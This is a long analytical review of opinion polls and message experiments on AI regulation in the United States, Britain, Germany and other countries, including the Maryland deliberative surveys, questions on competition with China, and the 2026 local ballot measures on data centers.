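The article doesn't show whether either kind of warning makes people want more regulation. The researchers asked participants about a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, measured support for AI governance and policies, but the main text gives no results for either measure. The data are public, so someone else could make the comparison.

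*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used a 2023 survey to relate people's sense of AI's risks to their support for bans. With trust and demographic traits held constant, people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (1.62 points on the seven-point scale) were 0.59 standard deviations more supportive of bans. The extinction headlines' effect of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is equivalent to about 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.23 standard deviations. This implies, roughly, that the headlines would raise average support for bans by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, from 4.7 to 4.9.

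Even that estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that perceived risk causes support for bans. People who already dislike AI may just give gloomy answers to both kinds of question. The estimate also treats belief in a catastrophe as the whole of perceived risk. In the 2023 survey, the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction averaged 3.86, just below the midpoint and the lowest of the four risk questions, while harm to future generations averaged 5.07. But five headlines are little exposure, and years of news coverage could have a larger effect.

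### Jobs, children and a real incident

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue for a public campaign about everyday harms. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation.

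They give three reasons why extinction warnings fail, all from general psychology. Reminders of death make people defensive. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic to them. People also remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives, and a child's distress is easier to connect to than an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues also point to internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 open letter on a pause and the extinction risk statement signed by leading AI scientists and executives. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news organizations reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that concrete tragedies made people curious about regulation. It doesn't show how many came to support a particular law, and heavy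 coverage of almost any AI story might have had a similar effect.

Some people who want less alarm about AI read the evidence the same way. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a large British message test, possibly the same research, in which extinction warnings largely failed while job loss and harm to children motivated people to act. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that voters leaned toward economic disruption when a pollster asked whether they worried more about that or about AI escaping human control. But a message can motivate people without changing poll results. A parent frightened for her child may call a senator about a rule she already supported, which wouldn't change the percentage in favor.

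Experiments that did measure support for policies have mixed results. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology, so describing a concrete harm can change policy views in at least part of the public. The positive messages in Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's experiment moved policy views the other way. Neither result shows whether a warning about jobs would increase support more than a warning about catastrophe, since that requires testing both on comparable groups.

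Most of this research also predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample to their theory, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed opinion about nuclear war even though nobody had lived through one. They explain that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about losing control of AI might work better after a real incident.

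That is roughly what Engagious reports from its focus groups. In late July, its script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of leading AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script described the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Some compared it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious concludes that the story made catastrophic risks plausible to people who had dismissed them as fearmongering.

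Along with the attack, the August script added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanizing. Without random assignment, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the attack. The July groups had also supported the policy measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so there may have been little room for a more convincing warning to raise support.

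## Does support survive counterarguments, costs and competition with China?

In a debate over an AI bill, voters would hear opponents argue that it slows innovation, raises prices and helps China. Many polls on AI policy omit those arguments or give them only a sentence. When pollsters include them, support for domestic safety rules usually stays between about 60% and 80%. Support for making rules with other countries holds up much less well, and in some polls only about half of voters back it.

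The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran the most thorough test, surveying 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 and 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, both times through opt-in panels.

### How the Maryland surveys work

The program tries to put each respondent in a lawmaker's position. In the 2025 survey, which took about 20 minutes, people went through five steps:

1. They read a briefing on what AI can do, its benefits (such as new drugs and several trillion dollars of economic growth) and its harms. It told them that experts disagree about the long-term dangers.
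2. They read about two approaches to regulation. The government can act after a product has hurt people, or it can require tests beforehand, as it does with new drugs.
3. They read a detailed proposal.
4. They read arguments for and against it in turn, and rated how convincing each one was.
5. They read the proposal again, scored it from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 10 ("very acceptable"), and chose "favor" or "oppose". They couldn't choose "not sure".

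According to the Program for Public Consultation's report on its 2024 survey, experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text, and the program changed it in response. The program also used a readability test to make sure that someone with a high school education could follow the text.

The first proposal, which is close to licensing, would require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an approved outside body would check each program for legal compliance, security and bias.

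### Arguments that people found convincing and still overruled

Respondents rated five arguments for the tests and five against. The table shows how many found each one very or somewhat convincing, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Argument about tests before use | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
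| **For:** the government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | 86% | 83% |
| **For:** companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | 84% |
| **For:** errors have already hurt people, such as thousands wrongly accused of benefit fraud | 87% | 84% |
| **For:** companies use AI against their own customers, as when insurers reject valid claims | 87% | 82% |
| **For:** many AI programs treat minorities, older people and women worse | 81% | 77% |
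| **Against:** caution would hurt innovation and raise prices | 51% | 60% |
| **Against:** the private sector can test faster than the government | 59% | 64% |
| **Against:** existing laws already make companies liable | 56% | 62% |
| **Against:** companies that harm customers will lose them | 49% | 59% |
| **Against:** federal bureaucrats would put their own bias into the tests | 66% | 69% |

In 2025 each opposing argument convinced a majority, but the supporting arguments convinced more people, 82% on average compared with 63%. The gap was proportionally larger among people with strong reactions. Between 33% and 47% called each supporting argument "very" convincing, compared with 19% to 25% for each opposing one. At the end, 79% favored the tests and 20% opposed them. Since 69% were at least somewhat convinced that federal officials would bias the tests, at least 48% favored the tests despite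 that concern (69 + 79 − 100 = 48).

The argument about biased bureaucrats was the opponents' strongest in both surveys. An objection to government power was also the more convincing one against a proposal to make companies tell the government, on request, how they trained their AI. The argument that officials who suspect wrongdoing should have to go to a judge first convinced 66%, compared with 59% for the argument that a company's secrets might leak. Opponents of AI rules may therefore gain more by attacking the regulator than by warning about lost innovation.

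Support for the program's proposals was as follows:

| Proposal | All, 2024 | Republicans / Democrats, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans / Democrats, 2025 | Independents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 81% | 76% / 88% | 79% | 84% / 81% | 63% |
| Audits, with required fixes | 77% | 74% / 82% | 78% | 82% / 78% | 65% |
| Disclosure of training data | 72% | 67% / 81% | 74% | 77% / 76% | 61% |
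| Labels on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people or events) | 83% | 83% / 85% | 80% | 83% / 81% | 65% |
| New federal AI agency | 74% | 68% / 81% | not asked | not asked | not asked |

Respondents to the second survey found the case against testing about six points more convincing on average than those in the first, but support for testing barely changed. Small changes are hard to interpret because the first survey covered registered voters and the second covered all adults.

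In 2024, under Joe Biden, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to favor the tests, but in 2025, under Donald Trump, Republicans were slightly more likely to favor them. Pew found that confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also shifted when the presidency changed hands, so many respondents probably picture the current administration running the tests.

The rise among Republicans came even though the White House had just published an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation as an obstacle to American dominance, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The program's director, Steven Kull, concludes that the public is wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

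Independents were the least supportive group. They had heard less about AI than the other groups and found the arguments on both sides less convincing, so the opponents' arguments don't seem to explain their lower support.

These surveys show what people thought after hearing both sides, but not how much the opposing arguments reduced support, because the program never asked for people's views before presenting the arguments. The 78% support for audits came from people who had just read ten arguments about testing but none about audits specifically.

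Some of the support was also lukewarm. In 2025, 70% of respondents scored the tests above 5, the point labeled "just tolerable", so at least 9% favored a proposal they found tolerable at best.

### Putting a price on caution

Other pollsters ask people to choose between caution and something they might lose because of it. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked whether the government should keep its safety and data-security rules for AI even if that meant developing AI more slowly. According to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% said it should, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

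In an Axios Harris poll the same year, reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred speed, even with mistakes along the way. Baby boomers were the most likely to prefer the slower approach (91%) and millennials the least (63%).

| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Cautious | Other | Unsure | Cautious, among those with a view |
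|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | keep safety and security rules, even if slower | develop as fast as possible, with fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 11% | 90% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | go slowly and get it right | go fast for breakthroughs | 77% | 23% | none shown | 77% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | careful approach to manage risks | move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | none shown | about 80% |
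| Fox News, May 2026 | protect the public interest | promote innovation | 80% | 19% | about 1% | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | more safety review | more AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |

*The last column is arithmetic, as is the unsure share for May 2026.*

In all five polls, 77% to 90% of people who took a side chose caution, despite different sponsors and wordings. But the questions involved only small sacrifices. As with Quinnipiac's question on independent standards, slower development isn't much of a loss to people who already think AI is moving too fast. "Breakthroughs" are more attractive, but no pollster asked respondents to accept a delay to a specific one, such as a cancer drug arriving two years later.

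Gallup's wording may also have increased support for caution. The cautious option was to "maintain" rules, which made it sound like current policy, although the United States had no general federal AI law. The question combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have chosen that option only because they cared about their data.

People who favor caution on AI also tend to trust it less. In Gallup's survey, 30% of those who wanted to keep the rules trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted speed. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68% of adults described themselves as knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, up from 60% a year earlier, but trust was still low and largely unchanged.

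### The race with China

Americans care about leading in AI but still prefer caution. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development. At least 59% therefore held both views (79 + 80 − 100 = 59).

Fox News asked the most direct question about China, and careful development won by about 8 in 10 to 2 in 10. The careful option was attractive, however, because it included managing risks to the United States but didn't mention that China might pull ahead, so respondents could choose it and assume that the country would keep its lead. When Politico's poll presented falling behind as the consequence of avoiding risks, nearly half of Trump's voters preferred to take the risks.

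The Maryland surveys don't fill this gap because none of their arguments against domestic rules mentioned China, even though competition was the White House's main objection to regulation by 2025. The AI Policy Institute came a little closer in June 2026. Before asking voters to choose between safety review and AI opportunity, it told them that some leaders wanted American companies to "stay ahead of foreign competitors". Republicans still chose safety review, by 62% to 23%.

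How much people care about winning the AI race depends on the question. The business group TechNet found in November 2025 that 69% of voters would be concerned if adversaries such as China were winning. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, had YouGov ask 1,000 registered voters in May how important it was to win. Half called it very or somewhat important (the group's executive summary gives 54%, but its chart adds up to 50%). A quarter instead chose the answer that AI is not a race and everyone benefits from technological progress. Only 39% of Democrats and 31% of Generation Z thought winning was important.

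Age differences in the two Fox News polls also suggest that China matters more to older voters. In December, when the alternative to caution was staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more cautious than those aged 65 and over. In May, when the alternative was innovation, the younger group was less cautious, with 66% putting the public interest first, compared with 88% of the older group.

Competition with China increases the appeal of rules that keep American technology out of China's hands. After hearing that export controls on AI software and hardware could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries, 64% of voters in an AIPI poll supported the controls and 16% opposed them. Support was higher among Republicans (72%) than Democrats (61%). When the same voters chose between two goals, 71% picked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving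 the country's strategic advantage, while 17% picked giving developers the freedom to innovate.

American Compass gave people arguments for and against selling advanced AI chips to China, then offered a compromise, also with arguments on both sides, in which companies could sell chips a year or two behind the best. It found that 58% wanted to ban all sales, 33% would allow only the older chips and 9% would allow the most advanced. The group campaigns for a complete ban, and its question order may have raised support for one. People had to choose between selling and prohibiting before they saw the compromise, and some may have stuck with their first answer. A total ban had the support of 69% of baby boomers but only 39% of Generation Z.

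Voters support the chip ban without wanting a general break with China. In the same survey, 66% wanted President Trump to seek a deal with Xi Jinping that would increase economic cooperation, and 12% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further.

### Why international rules do worse

In the May survey by Fox News (2026), voters put protecting the public ahead of innovation by 80% to 19%, but split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently.

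AIPI's June poll had similar results. It gave voters one argument for and one against each of eight proposals, and shared international safety standards did worst, with 55% in favor and 26% against. Voters gave more support to two domestic proposals, a requirement that AI companies protect their systems against foreign hackers (70% to 14%) and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report dangers (69% to 14%). Critics said that both would be costly for companies and that the second could help employees leak trade secrets.

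| Poll | What the United States would do | Objection that respondents heard | For | Against | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2024 | seek a treaty and an agency to regulate large-scale AI | an agency could inspect private companies and violate national sovereignty | 77% | 23% | 71% |
| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | seek a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | countries that don't sign would gain an advantage | 74% | 26% | 75% |
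| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | agree on shared safety standards | China would continue without restrictions | 55% | 26% | 49% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | coordinate rather than act independently | none reported | 51% | 49% | about 40% |

*Objections are shortened.*

The Maryland surveys seem to contradict the other two, but they gave respondents more reason to say yes. Before the question on large-scale AI, respondents read that AI problems cross borders, that similar treaties cover nuclear weapons, and that more than half of experts in one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. They also couldn't choose "not sure". Leaving undecided people out of AIPI's result raises it from 55% to 68%, nine points below the Maryland figure. The remaining gap could be due to the warning about China, the two years between the surveys or the change of president.

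Support for the weapons treaty fell from 81% to 74% between the Maryland surveys, the largest drop among the proposals that the program repeated. Competition doesn't clearly explain the drop. More respondents found the argument that non-signers would gain an advantage convincing (60%, up from 54%), but most of the decline came from Democrats, whose support fell from 85% to 77%.

Fox News probably got its low figure partly because acting independently sounds positive. It would be a mistake to report the 49% who wanted the United States to act alone as opponents of safety rules, because Congress could pass strict rules without consulting anyone. At least 29% of voters wanted the country both to act alone and to put the public's protection first (80 + 49 − 100 = 29).

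It also matters who the partners are. Gallup asked in 2025 how the United States should develop AI, and 42% chose working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% a smaller group of close allies, and 14% working independently. Among Republicans, only 19% chose working independently. The phrase in the Fox News report, "other countries", could include China, and cooperating with friendly countries to build technology is a smaller commitment than accepting shared limits. A campaigner for international standards would probably do better to name the partners, but an agreement that left out China would be open to the objection that AIPI's respondents heard.

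### What a survey can't imitate

The Maryland method gives both sides equal space and doesn't attribute the arguments to anyone. In a campaign, voters learn who supports a bill and who opposes it, often before they learn what it does. This can affect support, as in the joint poll on California's SB 1047, where the bill's lead shrank once respondents knew which public figures were on each side. Many of the Maryland Republicans who favored the tests might have reconsidered if they had been told that the president opposed regulation.

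Repetition is even harder to reproduce in a survey. Respondents read each argument once, while a well-funded campaign can repeat its best argument for months and drop the ones that don't work. The survey results give opponents some guidance on which argument to choose. But supporters can also advertise, and an AI accident during the campaign could help them more than any advertisement.

People who finish a 20-minute questionnaire may also be unusually patient. The 2025 survey had a response rate of 7.9%, and the program removed people who rushed through it. Support for the tests was 93% among people with postgraduate degrees and 75% among those with no more than a high school education, so losing less educated or less interested people would raise the measured level of support unless weighting fully corrected for it.

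The program could measure some of these effects without running a campaign. It could ask for a verdict both before and after presenting the arguments, and add the China argument for a random half of the sample. It could also tell some respondents where the president and the leaders of Congress stand, then contact everyone again a few months later.

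## Do people outside the United States want the same measures?

Americans might support AI safety rules for reasons specific to the United States, such as their feelings about Silicon Valley or the current president. Their answers could also reflect the habits of the few organizations that write most of the questions. Polls in other countries can help test both possibilities. Britain is the best place to start because its pollsters have asked about many of the same measures in the same language.

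### ControlAI's list

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, had YouGov ask 2,344 UK adults about its own proposals on January 16 and 17, 2025. Two of the proposals involve the AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute), a government team that tests advanced models with the companies' cooperation. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives these figures:

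| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
| Legal accountability for harm that AI causes | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| Ban on AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| AISI as a regulator | 74% |
| Licensing | 71% |
| Ban on AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
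| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

Support falls as the restrictions get heavier, from 82% for testing to 71% for licensing and 60% for the broadest ban. Of the three bans, the one on AI that could escape had 15 points more support than the one on AI that is smarter than humans, perhaps because an escape is obviously a malfunction, while greater intelligence could sound like a better product.

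ControlAI summarizes the questions without printing them and gives no figures for opposition. It also reports that people preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current unregulated approach. If respondents saw that description, the comparison was as lopsided as the AI Policy Institute's choice between guardrails and no regulation. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) covered the poll for TIME, which also used a headline about banning "smarter than human" AI, the least popular measure on the list.

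Support for the strictest measure was about the same in an earlier YouGov poll. In October 2023, 60% of British respondents thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). In an AIPI and YouGov poll a month earlier, 63% of American voters gave nearly the same answer.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a sponsor with different sympathies, also found little enthusiasm for superintelligence. It belongs to the partly industry-funded Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Only 21% of UK adults in its poll thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% hadn't known that leading AI labs were trying to. A majority wanted AI companies to be legally liable.

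### One institute, 58% and 89%

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents from a probability panel in late 2024, a better sample than the YouGov polls used. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 88% wanted the government or regulators to have the power to stop harmful AI products.

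In the survey's best-known result, 72% chose laws and regulation when asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous wave in 2022–23. The result is often misreported, for example by NatCen, a social research institute, as 72% supporting laws on AI. Support may be higher, because people can want a law without expecting it to reassure them.

The survey also found that 58% thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is safe. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 adults about regulation alone, and CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Differences between the questions probably explain at least part of the 31-point gap, since opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a year. The first survey apparently let people assign the job to other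 bodies as well, since more than 75% chose either the government or independent regulators, while the second asked whether they supported a single proposal.

### Six choices between two positions

The most detailed British poll is Diffusion's *UK Compass*, for which YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults between November 27 and December 19, 2025. Diffusion, a research group that advises campaigners on messages, ran it with CPS Insights. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* names the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, as its partner. The weighted results cover 2,774 people because they exclude those who wouldn't state their ethnicity or education. The reported margin of error is ±2.7 points, about the same as for a random sample of 1,300 people.

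Respondents read six pairs of positions and chose the one closer to their own.

| Subject | More protective position | Other position | Protective | Other | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety oversight | government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI | trusting companies to manage safety voluntarily | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| Copyright | creators must give permission and get paid | companies need lawful access to stay competitive | 70% | 17% | 14% |
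| American AI | makes the UK too dependent | keeps the UK at the cutting edge | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Children | tighter limits on AI tools | use them to prepare for a digital world | 67% | 23% | 11% |
| Digital ID | gives too much power to track people | makes services easier to use | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| Health records | don't share with private companies | share anonymized data to develop treatments | 48% | 41% | 11% |

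*Positions are shortened.*

The first pair resembles AIPI's question, in which American voters preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. The British margin is much wider, perhaps because trusting companies to act "voluntarily" is a weaker alternative than letting them write standards. Neither question offered an independent body as an option.

In the last pair, respondents had to weigh privacy against new medical treatments, a far more concrete benefit than American pollsters have put in their questions about safety rules. The protective side got less than half. Privacy isn't the same as protection from dangerous models, so the result doesn't apply directly to safety rules, but it's the best sign in these polls of how people respond when caution means giving up a specific benefit. Diffusion tells politicians in one of its recommendations that 67% to 78% of voters take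 the protective side on five of the six issues, but its own table shows this for only four.

In the same survey, 78% of adults wanted the government to have powers over AI companies, though 80% distrusted its ability to control AI. At least 58% therefore held both views (78 + 80 − 100 = 58).

People might prefer an independent regulator to AISI. Diffusion subtracted unfavorable from favorable ratings of institutions, and independent regulators scored +26, the highest of any it tested. AISI scored −8 and AI companies −24, though 54% of respondents had no opinion of AISI. In ControlAI's poll, 74% supported turning AISI into a regulator. If the same share of ControlAI's respondents had no opinion of AISI, at least 28% supported the change without having a view of the institution (74 + 54 − 100 = 28).

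When Diffusion asked which issues mattered most, a low single-digit percentage of people mentioned AI, compared with 29% for the cost of living and 23% for immigration. Diffusion still concludes that anxiety about AI is reshaping the electoral map, because people leaving the governing Labour Party were more worried about AI than those who stayed. That difference doesn't show that AI moved any votes, since people who have given up on a government are often gloomier about other things too.

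### What persuaded British listeners

Diffusion also played its respondents five recorded messages. They moved a slider between 0 and 100 as they listened, then gave each message a final score. A message about paying creators for their work got a final score of 75.4, one about an independent regulator got 72.7 and one about giving workers a say got 72.2. The message about innovation and growth scored lowest, at 67.1.

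The message about losing control of AI, in which the speaker asked for safeguards against "runaway" risks, did worst on the slider. After ten seconds it was at 53.9, while the others were above 61, and it finished at 66.1. Some groups rated it higher later, and the group most anxious about AI gave it a considered score of 77. The regulator message gained 11 to 18 points in every group within 12 seconds, as the speaker reached the proposal to let a regulator test, audit and switch off unsafe systems.

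Diffusion concludes that naming an actor, a harm and a remedy is the strongest predictor of a message's success. Five messages can't establish that, because they also differed in subject, length of argument and whom they blamed, and their considered scores were close together. The steep rise during the description of the regulator is better evidence because it happened within a single message, but the proposal came at the end of that message, after the case for it.

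Diffusion ran one split-ballot experiment, asking three random groups how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI. In the group that saw the basic question, 53% said it was extremely or very important. Adding "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" raised that to 63%. Adding "before China does" got 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. The familiar American argument about racing China therefore had little overall effect in Britain, where dependence on America was the stronger worry.

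The party results are less reliable. Diffusion's warning that mentioning the wrong rival "backfires" is based partly on people who voted Green in 2024, whose support for the China version was eight points lower than for the neutral one. These voters made up about 6% of the sample, or roughly 55 people per version, so even a 15-point difference could be due to chance.

### Germany before the AI Act

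In June 2023 the polling institute forsa phoned 1,506 people in Germany on randomly selected landline and mobile numbers for the federal government's press office. One yes-or-no question was whether there should be legal requirements for AI.

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) later estimated support at 90% by fitting a statistical model to the answers. They left out people with missing answers, so the raw figure may differ slightly. Support was 94% among people who intended to vote for left-wing parties, 88% among those who intended to vote for right-wing parties and 84% among everyone else. The question wasn't about a specific measure, so the closest American comparison is Verasight's 91% for some government regulation, rather than any poll on testing or licensing.

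The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, a law that bans some uses of AI and sets stricter rules for risky ones, when Germans were polled about it. Of those polled, 49% thought the EU's rules were appropriate, 32% not strict enough and 11% too strict. Although 92% gave an opinion, only 23% had heard of the rules, so at least 69% judged rules they hadn't known about. Their answers mostly reflected a general attitude. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable was the main influence on whether people thought the rules were strict enough. Even among those who found the rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements.

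### Twenty-five countries, and a gap in Asia

Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about AI in spring 2025. The median shares across countries were 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited than concerned. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, among the highest shares, while South Korea had the lowest, at 16%.

Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, while Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. An earlier survey review, GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, likewise found general support for AI rules across countries, and low to middling trust in governments and technology companies.

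Pew asked people how they felt about AI and whom they trusted to regulate it, not which measures they wanted, and its 25 countries didn't include China. Few published polls seem to have asked people in China or India about a named measure and given the exact wording of the question. Pew's finding that 89% of Indians trust their country to regulate AI doesn't show which measures they support, since they might want strict licensing or might be content with whatever officials decide.

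A Chinese poll would be hard to compare with an American one even if the wording were identical. China has required public generative AI services to pass security assessments since 2023, so a question about official approval before release would partly measure whether people accept current policy. Respondents might also hesitate to criticize that policy to a pollster.

### Why the same percentage can mean different things

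Translation is one reason polls are hard to compare across countries. German has separate words for the state (*Staat*) and the current cabinet (*Regierung*), so a translator of "the government should test AI models" has to choose between them. A German who distrusts the current ministers might answer the two versions differently. Even in English, "the government" usually means the ministers in power in Britain, while Americans often use it for the whole federal government. People in some countries also agree with statements more readily than people in others, which makes agree/disagree questions especially risky to compare.

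The meaning of "more regulation" depends on a country's existing law. In Germany it now means going beyond the AI Act, and in the United States it could mean the first general federal law. Britain is somewhere in between. The governing party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models but hasn't introduced a bill. Parker (2025) argues in an opinion article, *Great (public) expectations*, that both Britain and the EU have retreated toward lighter rules than they planned. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants AI to be "safe before sale".

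### Which findings travel

The table sets the foreign results beside the closest American ones.

| Measure | Outside the United States | United States | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government powers or company self-regulation | UK, 78% to 10% (Diffusion) | 62% to 24% (AIPI) | how the company option sounds |
| Independent oversight | UK, 89% (CIR Magazine) | 89% (Verasight) | a regulator or outside reviewers |
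| Government tests | UK, 82% (ControlAI) | 59% (AIPI) | AIPI included an opposing argument |
| Licensing or approval | UK, 71% (ControlAI) | 73% (AIPI, January 2025) | AIPI added safety standards |
| Liability for harm | UK, 82% (ControlAI) | 59% to 79% (several) | what counts as harm |
| Ban on more powerful AI | UK, 60% (ControlAI) | 21% or 63% (AIPI) | the alternative offered |
| International body | UK, 78% in 2023 (ControlAI) | 77% in 2024 (Maryland) | Maryland described a treaty and gave both sides |

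Dislike of self-regulation is the US finding that repeats most clearly abroad. It appears in polls by sponsors who want stricter rules and in a 2025 survey for the Tony Blair Institute, which promotes faster adoption of AI. Diffusion reports that a majority in that survey thought government, not companies, should be mainly responsible for AI safety. Independent oversight is popular in both countries, and many people in each want the government to act but doubt it will do the job well.

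The small gap between left and right in the United States also appears abroad, at least on general questions. In Germany it was only six points. NatCen cites American studies from 2021 and 2023 in which conservatives saw AI as risky but opposed oversight, though recent polls have found that most Republicans favor it.

The strongest evidence of a shared pattern comes from surveys that asked the same question in several countries. In the seven-country conjoint experiment, Americans, like people in the other countries, preferred safety over innovation. In Politico's September 2026 poll, support for a pause varied by only six points across six countries.

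Concern and trust vary between countries much more than these preferences do. Pew's figures for both differ by far more than question wording would normally explain. The foreign rival in the argument also changes, as Diffusion's experiment shows. The British polls can't be used to judge how firm the 60% support for a ban is, because ControlAI, unlike AIPI, doesn't report offering guardrails as an alternative.

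## Does support in polls turn into votes and laws?

In the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. This was the first large test of whether the attitudes measured in polls would turn into votes. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41, citing a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

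### What the 40 victories were

Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

| Type of measure | Number | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | approved |
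| Public vote required on certain large projects | 2 | approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | approved |
| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | approved |
| Advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 | rejected |
| Rezoning, land-use change or village agreement that would help a project | 6 | rejected |
| Review requirements for large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | rejected, the one result against limits |

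*Source: Ballotpedia's list, regrouped.*

Nine of the 40 were advisory votes with no legal force. Ohio had 21 of the measures, of which voters approved 15 and rejected six. Some reports simplify these results. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes all 40 as limits that voters approved, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that 21 restrictive measures passed in Ohio.

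Limits on data centers won both where supporters needed a yes vote and where they needed a no vote, so acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question, can't explain the results.

About half of the measures were in Ohio, so the 40 results aren't independent. The state has more than 200 data center projects planned or under construction, and a coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities draft their ballot language (WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026)). Nine Ohio communities approved versions of the same proposal, a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts that the group Conserve Ohio wants to add to the state constitution in 2027 (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026)).

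Other trackers give different totals. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures on the same day, partly because he included more of the moratoriums in Maine. Ballotpedia's total is also 47, but it covers the year up to mid-November and includes six earlier votes (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Harwood is the only exception in both counts.

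### How close the polls came

Across Lundry's 47 measures, the side that wanted limits received about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, which is very close to what polls found. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 72% of respondents said they would oppose a data center in their community, as did 76% of voters in both the NBC News and CBS News exit polls.

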